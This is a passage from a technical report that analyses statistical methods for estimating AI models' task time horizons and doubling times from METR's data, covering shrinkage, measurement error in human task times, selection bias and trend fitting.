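A pooled fit without release dates can also shrink horizons, but only towards the average of all the AI models. Suppose that average is one hour and the horizons typically differ from it by 2.5 doublings. With s at 0.8, the weight on an AI model's own measurement is 0.91, so a 12-hour horizon shrinks to 9.5 hours. This change is smaller than the one from shrinking towards the trend, but it would systematically lower the horizons of newer, better AI models and raise those of the oldest. Even a 6-hour horizon exactly on the trend would shrink to about 5 hours.

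Regressing these shrunken horizons on release date gives a trend that is too flat. If every AI model has the same w, shrinkage multiplies each horizon's distance from the average by w, which multiplies the trend's slope by w too. In the earlier example of five AI models released half a year apart, the true slope was 3 doublings a year and the horizons had a typical spread of 2.1 doublings. If every AI model has a measurement error of 0.5 doublings, w is 0.95 and the estimated doubling time is 4.2 months instead of 4.0. If the newest AI model instead has an error of 0.9 doublings, like Opus 4.6, the estimate is 4.4 months. Errors in unshrunken horizons make the slope less certain, but they don't bias it if they average zero at every date.

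Educational testing has the same problem. PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, gives each student only a fraction of its questions, so individual scores are noisy. A best estimate for each student would shrink towards the average and understate the differences between groups. PISA therefore publishes ten "plausible values" per student, which are random draws from the range of abilities that fit the student's answers. Researchers repeat their analysis with each set of draws, average the results and add the variation between them to their uncertainty.

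Random draws alone do not remove the flattening, because they are centered on the same shrunken estimates. The distribution they come from must also include the variable that the researcher wants to study. For time horizons, that variable is the release date, so correct plausible values would come from something very like a joint model. With τ at 0.4 and s at 0.8, measured horizons would typically be 0.9 doublings from the trend line, while best estimates shrunk towards the line would be only 0.2 away. Plausible values would be 0.4 away, which matches the true scatter. Someone who fits a new line to the best estimates from a joint model would therefore underestimate the scatter around the trend.

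Another solution is not to shrink the AI models at all. Nguyen and Fithian estimate each ability without pulling it towards an average, and shrink only the task difficulties. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a similar choice for its capabilities index. Barry (2026) introduced the current version in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It is a Bayesian statistical model that gives each AI model's capability a wide, flat prior and uses no release dates. Cutting feedback, which draws sets of horizons from a fit without dates, would also need priors like these to avoid flattening the trend.

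### Near the end of the task suite

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much a few more long tasks can matter. Its horizon rose only from 289 to 320 minutes under version 1.1, but its interval narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729, so s fell from 0.90 to 0.54. With a trend scatter of 0.4, the weight on the measurement would have risen from 17% to 36%. If the trend had predicted 200 minutes, the joint estimate would have risen from 212 minutes to 237. Most of that increase would have come from better precision, because the joint estimate would still have risen to 228 minutes if the measured horizon had stayed at 289.

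For Claude Mythos Preview, the runs contain little information about how long its horizon might be. An AI model with a curve slope of 0.6 would pass 86% of four-hour tasks if its horizon were 32 hours and 92% if it were 64 hours. On 30 such tasks, the difference is about two passes, which chance differences in task difficulty could easily produce. Only tasks of a day or more would separate the two cases clearly, and version 1.1 has very few of them.

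The joint estimate would then rely on the trend. Suppose the runs show only that an AI model's horizon is at least 16 hours, and the trend predicts exactly 16. The posterior is the upper half of the trend's bell curve. If the scatter τ is 0.4, the posterior median is 19 hours and the horizon has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding 30 hours. If τ is 0.6, the median is 21 hours and the 2.5% threshold is 41 hours. This upper limit comes entirely from the assumed trend and its scatter, though it could be mistaken for a measurement.

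The upper limit of METR's bootstrap interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, is unreliable because resampling can't add tasks longer than those in the suite. Converting the interval into a standard error, s, gives about 0.7, which is lower than for Opus 4.6 and surely too low. A joint model fitted directly to the runs avoids this conversion.

Horizons near the upper end of the task suite may also be too long on average. The shrinkage formula assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, but METR argues in its March review that most of the longest human times are probably overestimates, as extreme values in noisy data tend to be. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the human times, refitted the horizons and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the horizons of AI models before Opus 4.5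 changed little. METR warns against relying on these numbers, since the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes more than doubled it. Shrinkage would lower a horizon that was above the trend line, but it wouldn't remove this bias, because if several recent AI models have horizons that are too long, the line itself is too high at the recent end.

### The regularization mistake

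METR's own code contained some accidental shrinkage until 3 March 2026. Instead of maximizing the weighted log-likelihood, it maximized

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The β² term penalized steep curves, so every success curve was too shallow. METR has since raised the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The penalty changed the horizons indirectly, because the fitted horizon has to make the predicted number of passes match the actual number. Most tasks are shorter than a strong AI model's horizon. A shallower curve predicts more failures on those tasks, so the fitted horizon must be longer to compensate. Suppose an AI model passes 90% of a set of one-hour tasks and 60% of an equally large set of eight-hour tasks. The best-fitting curve has a slope of 0.60 and a horizon of 12.8 hours. If a penalty lowers the slope to 0.50, the horizon rises to 15.8 hours.

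Removing the penalty in this example shortens the horizon by 19%, and METR's correction shortened the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. For weak AI models, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so the penalty made their horizons too short instead. The penalty lowered 80% horizons for all AI models.

The mistake therefore made the trend steeper as well as raising the recent horizon estimates. In the five-model example, shortening only the newest horizon by 20% would lengthen the doubling time from 4.0 to 4.2 months.

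### AI models that set records

METR counts 17 of the 33 AI models on the first suite as state of the art, and 11 of the 14 on version 1.1. If these AI models qualified by having the longest measured horizon so far, their measured horizons are too long on average.

If two AI models with the same true horizon are released in the same week, only the one with the higher measured horizon can hold the record. If their measurement errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the record holder's horizon is overestimated by 0.28 doublings on average, or about 22%. With a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings, the overestimate is about 42%. Errors that both AI models share don't contribute to this, because they don't affect which one has the higher measured horizon.

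A bias that was the same for every AI model would not change the doubling time, but this one affects only later models, because the first in a series sets a record whatever its error. If each of the other four AI models in the example had beaten an equally good rival, the doubling time would fall from 4.0 to 3.9 months. If the newest also had an error of 0.9, the doubling time would fall to 3.7 months. The effect is modest, and it would shrink with more long tasks but not with more releases.

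A joint model can mostly avoid this bias if it includes every AI model that METR tested, because shrinkage allows for the luck in an unusually high measurement. The analyst can then find the best AI model at each date in every posterior draw, instead of choosing the record-holders beforehand. Shrinkage works less well if only record-holders enter the fit, because their errors also raise the trend line that shrinkage pulls them towards. However, a line fitted to every release describes typical releases rather than the frontier, and small, cheap AI models far below the frontier increase the trend scatter.

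Leaving out poorly measured AI models creates a different selection effect. Epoch AI includes an AI model in its index only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 0.1 and 0.9, since scores outside that range give little information about its exact capability. METR publishes a horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable. These rules are sensible, but they could exclude an AI model that is too strong for most of the available tests, which would remove one of the highest points from the trend.

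### When an AI model breaks the trend

Shrinkage can hide a real jump. Suppose an AI model has a true horizon of 24 hours when the trend predicts 6, and the measured horizon is exactly right. With τ at 0.4 and s at 0.8, the joint estimate is 7.9 hours, with a 95% range of 4.9 to 12.9. The AI model is two doublings above the trend, but the estimate puts it close to the trend and the range excludes its true horizon. People who watch the trend for safety reasons care most about this kind of AI model.

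Claude Mythos Preview may have been far above the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's own tests, in which the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert over 40 hours, and concludes that the model's horizon is probably above 40 hours. Three tasks are not much evidence. But in the earlier illustration, where the trend predicted 16 hours and the runs set only a lower limit, a joint model with a trend scatter of 0.4 would put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours at about one in a thousand, which is far too confident for an AI model that METR's suite could hardly measure.

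The easiest safeguard is to report the unshrunken horizon and the weight w next to the joint estimate. Readers can then see that the estimate of 7.9 hours comes from giving a 24-hour measurement a weight of 20%. But they still have to decide which figure to believe.

Changing the assumed shape of the trend scatter deals with the problem more directly. A bell curve with a typical gap of 0.4 makes a gap of two doublings practically impossible. Student's t distribution has a similar peak but much heavier tails, so it allows for an occasional AI model far from the line. The version with 3 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.4 gives these results for a measured horizon of 24 hours:

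| Measurement error s | Bell curve | Heavier tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 doublings | 7.9 hours (4.9–12.9) | 9 hours (5–30) |
| 0.3 doublings | 14.6 hours (10.5–20.2) | 21 hours (14–32) |

With heavy tails, a precise measurement far from the line mostly determines the estimate. When the measurement is noisy, the estimate still stays closer to the trend, but its range is now wide enough to include 24 hours. But the analyst has to choose how heavy to make the tails, because 15 or 20 AI models are too few to show it.

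A better test for a jump is to fit the trend to earlier AI models only, then compare its prediction with the new AI model's unshrunken horizon. The expected size of the gap combines the trend scatter, the measurement error and the uncertainty of the trend line. If the line's uncertainty is 0.2 doublings and s is 0.8, a gap of two doublings is 2.2 standard deviations, and chance would put an AI model at least that far above the trend line about once in 70 tries. If s is 0.3, the same gap is 3.7 standard deviations, and the probability falls to about one in 10,000.

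Opus 4.6 was not clearly a break from the trend by this test. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. But Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 was on the trend, with a horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 131 days implies a horizon of about 8 hours for Opus 4.6. The measured horizon was 0.6 doublings above that, which is less than its standard error. Cotra may well have been right that progress was speeding up, but this horizon was weak evidence for it.

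Epoch AI made a similar comparison in November for its capabilities index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above the trend among reasoning models released before OpenAI's Astra. The index doesn't use release dates, so the trend had not already lowered that score.

A single high score can't show whether the trend has changed or one AI model is unusually good. Several in a row are more informative. With s at 0.3, one AI model a doubling above the prediction is 1.9 standard deviations out. If three in succession are each a doubling above and their errors are independent, their average is 2.8 standard deviations out. AI models released close together share many of their errors, so the evidence from three of them would be weaker than this.

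## Tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty

Most of the horizons compared so far are at 50% success. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which matter more to anyone who wants to rely on an AI model. The 80% horizons depend much more on tasks that are unusually hard for their length.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss points out that "80% success" can mean two things when equally long tasks differ in difficulty. The typical 80% horizon is the human time at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal 80% horizon is the human time at which the model's average success rate over all tasks of that length is 80%. In the simple joint model, setting a task's deviation ε to zero gives the typical horizon, and averaging the success rate over the bell curve of deviations gives the marginal horizon.

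Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a curve slope of 1 on tasks of any given difficulty, and that the task scatter is 2.2 doublings, as Moss estimates. Its chance of success is 50% on a 64-minute task of average difficulty, 12% on one that is two doublings harder, and 88% on one that is two doublings easier. The last two chances average 50%, as do those for any pair of 64-minute tasks that are harder and easier than average by the same amount. If the deviations are symmetric, the two definitions therefore agree at 50%, however large the scatter is.

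On an average 24-minute task the AI model's chance is 80%. A task two doublings easier raises this to 97%, but one two doublings harder lowers it to 35%, so the pair averages only 66%. Easy tasks can't compensate for hard ones when success is already close to 100%. To average 80% over all tasks, the AI model needs shorter ones:

| Success rate | Typical horizon | Marginal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 hours 47 minutes | 5 hours 29 minutes |
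| 50% | 64 minutes | 64 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |

Below 50% the order reverses, because a few unusually easy tasks keep the average up.

Moss and Barry both prefer the marginal definition, and so do Nguyen and Fithian, who define every horizon as an average over a random task from a new family. This seems right for most uses, because someone with an hour-long task rarely knows whether its difficulty is average for an AI model. But marginal horizons at very high success rates depend on the hardest few percent of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues say their data are too limited to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

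### The dispute over METR's 80% horizons

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's original figure of about 15 minutes. Moss treated METR's 80% horizons as roughly typical and concluded that they overstate what AI models can do by about a factor of ten. Moss found the best AI models' marginal horizon of around 6 minutes rather short but believable, because AI models often miss subtle intentions on a first attempt.

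Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's main authors, replied in the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because the fit near one hour includes every run on every task of about that length and METR never calculates an average difficulty. Barry agreed, saying that a model with an explicit term for task scatter needs an extra step to average over the scatter, but that in a model without that term, the scatter should already affect the shape of the fitted curve. Moss accepted that "typical" was the wrong label but doubted that METR could get marginal horizons without averaging over the tasks' deviations.

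The mathematics mostly supports Barry. Averaging a logistic curve over a bell curve of difficulties gives something very close to another logistic curve with a smaller slope:

average slope ≈ β / √(1 + 0.35β²σ²)

With β = 1 and σ = 2.2, the average slope is about 0.6. Fitting the pass rates at each length would give this flatter curve without estimating σ. The first example in this report had the same slope and the same 64-minute horizon. Its 80% horizon was 13 minutes, much closer to the marginal 12 minutes than to the typical 24.

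METR's data suggest the same. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 2 explicitly averages over task scatter, unlike the shared-slope curve, yet the two give nearly identical success curves for the strongest AI models. METR's March review also tried local regression, which estimates the success rate at each length from tasks of similar length without assuming an S-shaped curve. The percentage changes in the review imply that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 67 minutes by this method and 70 minutes by METR's usual one. Moss is right that the match isn't guaranteed, since skewed deviations or a scatter that changes with length could make the results differ. But a tenfold error would be hard to miss in a comparison like this.

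### A gap too large for the scatter

Moss's typical horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 26 times the marginal one. For the newest AI model in the original post, which Kwa thought was Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa gives Moss's typical horizon as 110 minutes and the marginal one as 5 minutes, a ratio of 22. Kwa gives METR's figure as 42 minutes. Moss's forecasts have a similar gap. With a straight trend, Moss expects the typical 80% horizon to reach one month in February 2029 and the marginal one to reach it 20 months later, in October 2030. At Moss's doubling time, 20 months is about 4.7 doublings, or a factor of 25.

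Task scatter alone cannot produce a gap this large. The gap is greatest when an AI model passes every task below a certain difficulty and fails the rest. Its typical 80% horizon then equals its 50% horizon. Its marginal 80% horizon is shorter, because 80% of tasks of that length must be easy enough to pass. If difficulty follows a bell curve, this requires a margin of 0.84 standard deviations. One standard deviation in Moss's fit is a factor of 4.7 in task length, so the typical horizon is at most 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, times the marginal one. The ratio is smaller when success falls more gradually with difficulty, and it was about 2 in the example above.

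Moss's equations also give each task its own discrimination, and Barry noted that a marginal horizon has to average over this as well. Tasks with very low discrimination are close to coin tosses, even for AI models that should find them easy, so they pull the average success rate down. The same example shows how much this could matter. Suppose discriminations vary around the same median, independently of difficulty:

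| Range covering 95% of discriminations | Marginal 80% horizon | Typical ÷ marginal |
|---|---|---|
| No variation | 12 minutes | 2.0 |
| Tenfold | 11 minutes | 2.2 |
| Hundredfold | 9 minutes | 2.6 |

The safety benchmarks discussed earlier showed about tenfold variation. The ratios also depend on which discrimination is treated as "typical". With the mean instead of the median, the last two ratios would be about 2.5 and 4.2, both far below 26.

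Coin tosses alone could produce 26 only if every AI model had an even chance of success on nearly two in five tasks. An AI model that attempts such a task six times gets the same result every time in only 3% of cases, so at most about 63% of all sets of runs could be unanimous. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were unanimous.

Moss attributed the gap to a sizable proportion of tasks being as hard as tasks 22 times as long. But a factor of 22 is two standard deviations, and the fitted bell curve puts only about 2% of tasks beyond that point. A ratio near 26 would require roughly a fifth of tasks to be beyond it. Something else in the calculation probably accounts for most of the gap, so Moss's marginal horizons are not a good reason to divide METR's 80% horizons by ten.

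Barry's Bayesian version of METR's calculation also used the marginal definition and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. If that factor holds for the AI model with Moss's 5-minute horizon, Barry's figure would be over 80 minutes, about 16 times Moss's, even though both analysts used the same definition. Barry guessed that the main reason for the difference was how each analyst treated tasks whose human times are only estimates.

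### Errors in the human times

Two tasks recorded at one hour may seem unequally hard for AI because one actually takes humans three hours. METR's procedure and Moss's both treat the recorded times as exact, so Moss's task scatter includes errors in those times.

For METR's March review, Barry measured the errors by comparing different people's completion times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with later successful timings. The factors of 3 and 4 given earlier, which cover 80% of single attempts and 80% of estimates respectively, correspond to standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05 in natural logarithms. Averaging n attempts divides the 0.78 by √n.

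Moss's factor of 4.7 is 1.55 on the same scale. Variances add when errors are independent, so the squares can be compared:

| Source of the human time | Standard deviation | Variance relative to Moss's scatter |
|---|---|---|
| One timed attempt | 0.78 | 25% |
| Two timed attempts | 0.55 | 13% |
| Four timed attempts | 0.39 | 6% |
| Expert's estimate | 1.05 | 46% |

Errors in human times therefore have the effect Barry describes, and they are large for estimated tasks. They matter less across the whole suite, because only 29% of the human times are estimates and another 29% of the tasks are very short ones, for which Barry assumed no timing error. If the remaining tasks have two timings each, errors in human times account for about 19% of Moss's variance. Removing these errors would reduce the scatter from a factor of 4.7 to about 4, and the largest possible ratio of typical to marginal horizons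 from 3.7 to 3.2.

Barry had earlier recalled a less favorable figure, that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3. Korenblit converted this to a standard deviation of about 1.25, which would raise the estimates' share from 46% to 65%. The share for the whole suite would still be only about a quarter.

These errors flatten the success curve in the same way as real differences in difficulty. Kwa expects METR's 80% horizons to rise towards the true marginal horizons if the errors are removed, and to rise further, to the typical horizons, if the differences in difficulty are removed too. Moss's typical horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 21 minutes, is above METR's 15, as Kwa's account predicts, but Moss's marginal horizon, 0.8 minutes, is below it. METR's review suggests that correcting the errors might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% rise is plausible.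 That is much less than the doubling in Barry's Bayesian fit. Barry's 50% horizons were often higher as well, which Barry attributed partly to the selection of tasks.

Some errors are systematic. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that the people METR timed could drop tasks they were making no progress on, and that most were in effect cut off at eight hours. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a hard task's recorded time may come from the few people who finished it quickly. Comparing successful attempts cannot reveal this bias.

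### Adding noise in order to remove it

Barry corrected the horizons for these errors by simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, the method mentioned earlier that adds noise and then extrapolates back to none. The steps were:

1. Multiply each human time by a random factor. The variance of its logarithm is λ × 0.78²/n for a task with n successful timings and λ × 1.05² for an estimated one. The very short tasks stay as they are.
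2. Refit the horizons, and repeat with 200 noisy data sets at each value of λ.
3. Fit the curve horizon(λ) = horizon(0) × exp(cλ) to the results.
4. Set λ to −1, which represents removing the original noise.

At λ = 1, the added noise is as large as the noise Barry thinks the data already contain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted curve multiplies the 50% horizon by about 1.57 at this point. Going equally far in the other direction divides it by 1.57, which gives the fall from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes mentioned earlier. Barry also tried other success curves, including a Weibull curve borrowed from survival analysis. The review gives the corrected horizons and the percentage changes, from which the original values follow approximately:

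| Success curve | 50% horizon | Corrected | 80% horizon | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 21 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |
| Local regression | – | – | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 23 min |

Local regression has no corrected 50% horizon because some of the noisy fits never crossed 50%.

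Barry noticed that the correction brings the different curves' 50% horizons much closer together, which gives some support for a horizon of 7 or 8 hours. But the shared-slope result is a little suspicious. Its 50% and 80% horizons both fell by 6%, so the correction apparently did not change the slope, even though errors in human times should flatten a shared slope too. The corrected 80% horizon from the shared-slope fit is therefore probably too short.

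A simpler check is to cap every human time at eight hours. Barry thinks several tasks really are at least that long, so the cap should only affect times that might be exaggerated. The cap lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. The true effect of the errors could be larger, because the cap doesn't correct errors such as a two-hour task recorded at six hours.

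SIMEX also depends on the kind of error. Barry's version assumes classical error, meaning that recorded times are scattered around the true length. This makes sense for timed attempts, and it implies that the longest recorded times are mostly too long. Experts' estimates may instead have Berkson error, meaning that the true lengths are scattered around the estimate. This happens if, for example, an expert gives eight hours to every task of a certain kind, and those tasks really take eight hours on average. Berkson error doesn't exaggerate the longest times.

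*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows, for a related quantity estimated from repeated runs, that SIMEX overcorrects when the error is Berkson. Adding noise changes the result in the same direction whether the error is Berkson or classical, so the SIMEX curve cannot be used to tell which kind is present. Most tasks of eight hours or more have only estimated times, so the distinction matters most for the AI models with the largest corrections. METR could test for it on the tasks that have both estimates and timings, by regressing the logarithm of the timed length on that of the estimate. A slope near 1 would suggest Berkson error, and a clearly smaller slope would suggest classical error.

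### Human time as an unknown

A joint model that treats true human times as unknown doesn't need this extrapolation. Suppose an expert estimates a task at eight hours, but the AI models' results make it look like an ordinary two-hour task. The task may take people less than eight hours, or it may be easy for AI. With a true scatter of a factor of 4, Barry's figure for the error in estimates, and all true lengths equally likely beforehand, the joint model would attribute a little over a third of the gap to error in the estimate. It would revise the task's length to about 5 hours and treat the rest of the gap as a real difference in difficulty. If two people had completed the task in about eight hours, the model would attribute only about an eighth of the gap to error in the recorded time.

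This division requires knowing how large the timing errors are, and a single average per task is not enough to estimate that. An error in the recorded time and a real deviation in difficulty both make AI models do better or worse than the recorded time predicts, so only their combined size can be estimated from the averages. Moss, who worked with the averages, expected the results of such a fit to depend mostly on the prior.

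Individual timings solve this because two people's times on the same task can differ only because of timing error. The hypothetical completions of munge_data in 40 and 78 minutes differ by 0.67 in natural logarithms, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.47 for one attempt, however hard the task is for AI. One pair is very weak evidence, but METR has hundreds of attempts, and Korenblit found that the individual records were already in METR's public repository. The recorded times have a long tail of slow attempts, whereas the logarithm of a Weibull variable always has its longer tail on the fast side, which explains why the Weibull distribution fitted worst. For tasks that nobody has completed, the size of the error still has to be inferred from tasks with both estimates and timings.

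The marginal horizon then depends on what the user knows about a task. The average should include only real differences in difficulty if the task's human time is known, and also the error in the estimate if the time has only been estimated. With a scatter of a factor of 4, the AI model with the 64-minute horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes for tasks of known length and 11 minutes for tasks whose length an expert had estimated.

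## Whether the doubling time changes

The two methods give the same doubling time in the closest comparison. On version 1.1 of the task suite, METR's two-stage procedure gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. Moss's joint model, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 (131 days, with an interval of 113 to 155).

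Such a close match is partly luck, because the two analyses differ in several ways:

| | METR | Moss |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | 11, all at the frontier when they came out | About 15, including some behind the frontier |
| Newest AI model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | Weighted by family | Independent, with no family weights |
| Success curve | One slope per AI model, slightly too shallow because of the regularization mistake | One discrimination per task |

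Any of these could change the doubling time by a few days. For example, with METR's 11 AI models, the doubling time would be about 8 days shorter if Opus 4.5's horizon were twice as long, so it matters which AI model is the newest. METR's own figure was 129 days by October, after it had corrected the regularization mistake. Moss's figure is probably about 5 days (4%) too short because Moss treats human times as exact.

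No published reanalysis seems to fit both procedures to the same runs of the same AI models. Doing so would be a better test, and fairly easy, since METR's runs and Moss's code are public. The choice of tasks would affect both results alike, so a gap of 15 days could be meaningful even though both published intervals are much wider than that.

Liu and colleagues' method, BRIDGE, pools several benchmarks without using release dates and gives a doubling time of about 6 months. Pooling probably explains little of the difference from 131 days. Their AI models go back to GPT-2, and they compare their result with METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025, not with the faster trend since 2023. They also predict human time from difficulty, and reversing that regression would shorten the doubling time from 6 months to about 4.9. Partly because of the direction of the regression, their horizon for the best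 AI model is only about two hours, whereas METR estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 with its first suite. BRIDGE is useful evidence that horizons also grow exponentially on other benchmarks, but it can't show how a change of procedure affects METR's doubling time.

### When the weights matter

Least squares gives every AI model the same weight in the trend. A joint model gives each one a weight of roughly

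1/(τ² + s²)

where τ is the trend scatter and s is the AI model's measurement error. If METR measured every AI model equally well, these weights would all be equal and both procedures would draw the same line. The weights are also nearly equal if the trend scatter is much larger than the measurement errors. And if the horizons are exactly on a straight line, the slope is the same whatever the weights. (The formula treats measurement errors as independent, while a full joint model also allows for errors that AI models share.)

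The procedures differ most when a poorly measured AI model is far from the line and came out near the beginning or end of the period. Suppose that the trend scatter is 0.3 doublings and that five AI models have these results:

| Release date (years) | Log horizon | Horizon | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4 minutes | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 12 minutes | 0.4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 34 minutes | 0.4 | 4 |
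| 1.5 | 6.4 | 84 minutes | 0.4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.5 hours | 1.2 | 0.65 |

Equal weights give a trend slope of 3.36 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 3.6 months. With the weights in the table, the newest AI model counts about a sixth as much as each of the others, and the slope is 3.08, or a doubling time of 3.9 months. This is close to the 4.1 months estimated from the first four AI models alone.

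Weighting lengthens the doubling time here only because the newest AI model's horizon is about one doubling above the line through the other four. If its log horizon were 7.0, about one doubling below that line, precision weights would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to 4.3. In both cases, an error of one doubling in the newest AI model's horizon changes the slope by 0.40 with equal weights but by only 0.13 with precision weights. Precision weights also reduce the standard error of the slope from 0.55 to 0.41.

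The benefit of weighting depends on the trend scatter, τ. If τ were 1 in this example, the weighted doubling time would be 3.7 months, almost the same as with equal weights. With that much scatter, AI models often differ from the trend by a whole doubling, so even a perfectly measured horizon is only a rough guide to where the line should be.

### The newest AI models

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to the trend, but the weights were much more equal then than they are now that the trend line can include Claude Opus 4.6. The estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 is probably also too long, and METR's correction for errors in human task times lowers it from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

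A rough calculation suggests that the weights still make little difference. METR's release note for version 1.1 gives horizons and intervals for seven AI models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5. Adding Opus 4.6 makes eight, of which six came out between February 2025 and February 2026. With a trend scatter of 0.4 and independent errors, the doubling times are:

| AI models | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Equal weights | Precision weights |
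|---|---|---|---|
| Eight since March 2023 | 12 hours | 133 days | 136 days |
| Eight since March 2023 | 7 hours 38 minutes | 137 days | 138 days |
| Six since February 2025 | 12 hours | 107 days | 111 days |
| Six since February 2025 | 7 hours 38 minutes | 125 days | 123 days |

These figures are approximate, partly because the seven older horizons date from before METR corrected its regularization mistake. But the weights never change the doubling time by more than 4 days. Opus 4.6 is too close to the line for its weight to matter much, and in the longer period the two versions of GPT-4 strongly influence the slope.

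The possible bias in Opus 4.6's horizon matters more, especially over a short period. Correcting it lengthens the doubling time since February 2025 by 18 days with equal weights and 12 days with precision weights. Precision weighting therefore reduces the effect of the bias without removing it, and would help less if several recent horizons were too long. The human times of the longest tasks are a bigger concern than the least-squares method for judging whether progress sped up in the past year.

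*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of AI coding agents, describes METR's rule of leaving AI models with horizons above 16 hours out of the fitted line. This gives some poorly measured AI models a weight of zero, even though one measured at 15 hours still counts fully. The rule sensibly avoids treating an unreliable number as exact, but it tends to make the recent trend too flat, because it drops AI models whose horizons are overestimated and keeps equally good ones whose horizons are underestimated. A joint model could instead include an AI model like Claude Mythos Preview and use its results only as evidence that its horizon is long.

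### Joining the old and new task suites

METR reused the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in its trend back to 2019 because running these models on version 1.1 would have required significant changes to the scaffold. The resulting trend line, which mixes old and new horizons, fits slightly less well than the old line but has the same doubling time.

Stitching works only if the old horizons would be about the same on the new suite. That is plausible for these three AI models, because their horizons depend mainly on very short tasks, and both suites have 66 of those. All 73 new tasks come from HCAST, where tasks take at least a minute and GPT-3.5 succeeded only 1% of the time. Reusing old horizons would have been a worse idea for GPT-4, whose horizons were considerably lower on the new suite.

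A joint model could link the suites through the tasks they share, much as exam boards repeat some questions to compare students from different years. Each shared task would have one difficulty, estimated from the results of every AI model that attempted it on either suite. The same fit could then include AI models that METR ran only on the first suite, such as Grok 4, and those it ran only on version 1.1.

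METR changed the definitions of 40 of the 155 tasks in both suites, and the joint model should treat those 40 as new tasks. That leaves 115 tasks to link the suites. If these include all the very short tasks, only 49 are longer, and the longer tasks matter most for recent AI models. AI models tested on both suites, such as o3 and GPT-5, would strengthen the link. A careful fit would also include a term for METR's change of evaluation software.

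Linking the suites would put all the AI models on one scale of ability, but it would not fully settle whether the doubling time since 2023 is 165 days, as on the first suite, or 131 days, as on the second. Converting ability into human time still requires the average difficulty of tasks of each length, which depends on which tasks METR chose. A joint fit to both suites would average over the old and new tasks and probably give a doubling time between 131 and 165 days.

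The much longer tasks that METR added in November raise a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold beyond the current range. If each doubling of human time above 16 hours added only half as much difficulty as before, and ability kept rising at the same rate, the doubling time would fall from 4.3 months to about 2.2 once horizons passed 16 hours. Under a procedure that assumes a straight-line relationship, this would look like faster progress. The fall to 3.6 months that Faisal reports could therefore be due to the new tasks, to faster progress, or to both. A plot of estimated difficulty against human time for the new tasks would help show which.

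### The shape of the trend

The estimated doubling time depends much more on the period the trend line is fitted to than on the estimation procedure. METR's estimate is 196 days for the period since 2019 but 89 days for the period since 2024, so growth may not have been exponential throughout.

Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time:

- **Linear:** ability rises by the same amount every year, so the horizon grows exponentially.
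- **Quadratic:** the yearly rise in ability itself increases steadily, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially.
- **Power law:** ability rises with a power of time. An exponent above 1 means that growth speeds up, and one below 1 means that it slows down.
- **Saturating:** ability follows an S-curve up to a ceiling.

(When METR writes that a "linear" trend fits badly, it means a horizon that grows by the same number of minutes every year. Moss's linear trend is METR's exponential one.)

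The leave-one-out scores of the four shapes differ by at most about 6 points on version 1.1 and about 3 points with both suites merged. The fitted exponent of the power law did not support a slowdown. Replying to Moss, Thomas Kwa guessed that the linear trend and a power law slightly steeper than linear would fit best if the data went back to 2019.

The forecasts are much further apart than the scores. These are Moss's mean dates for 50% horizons, with 95% intervals:

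| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
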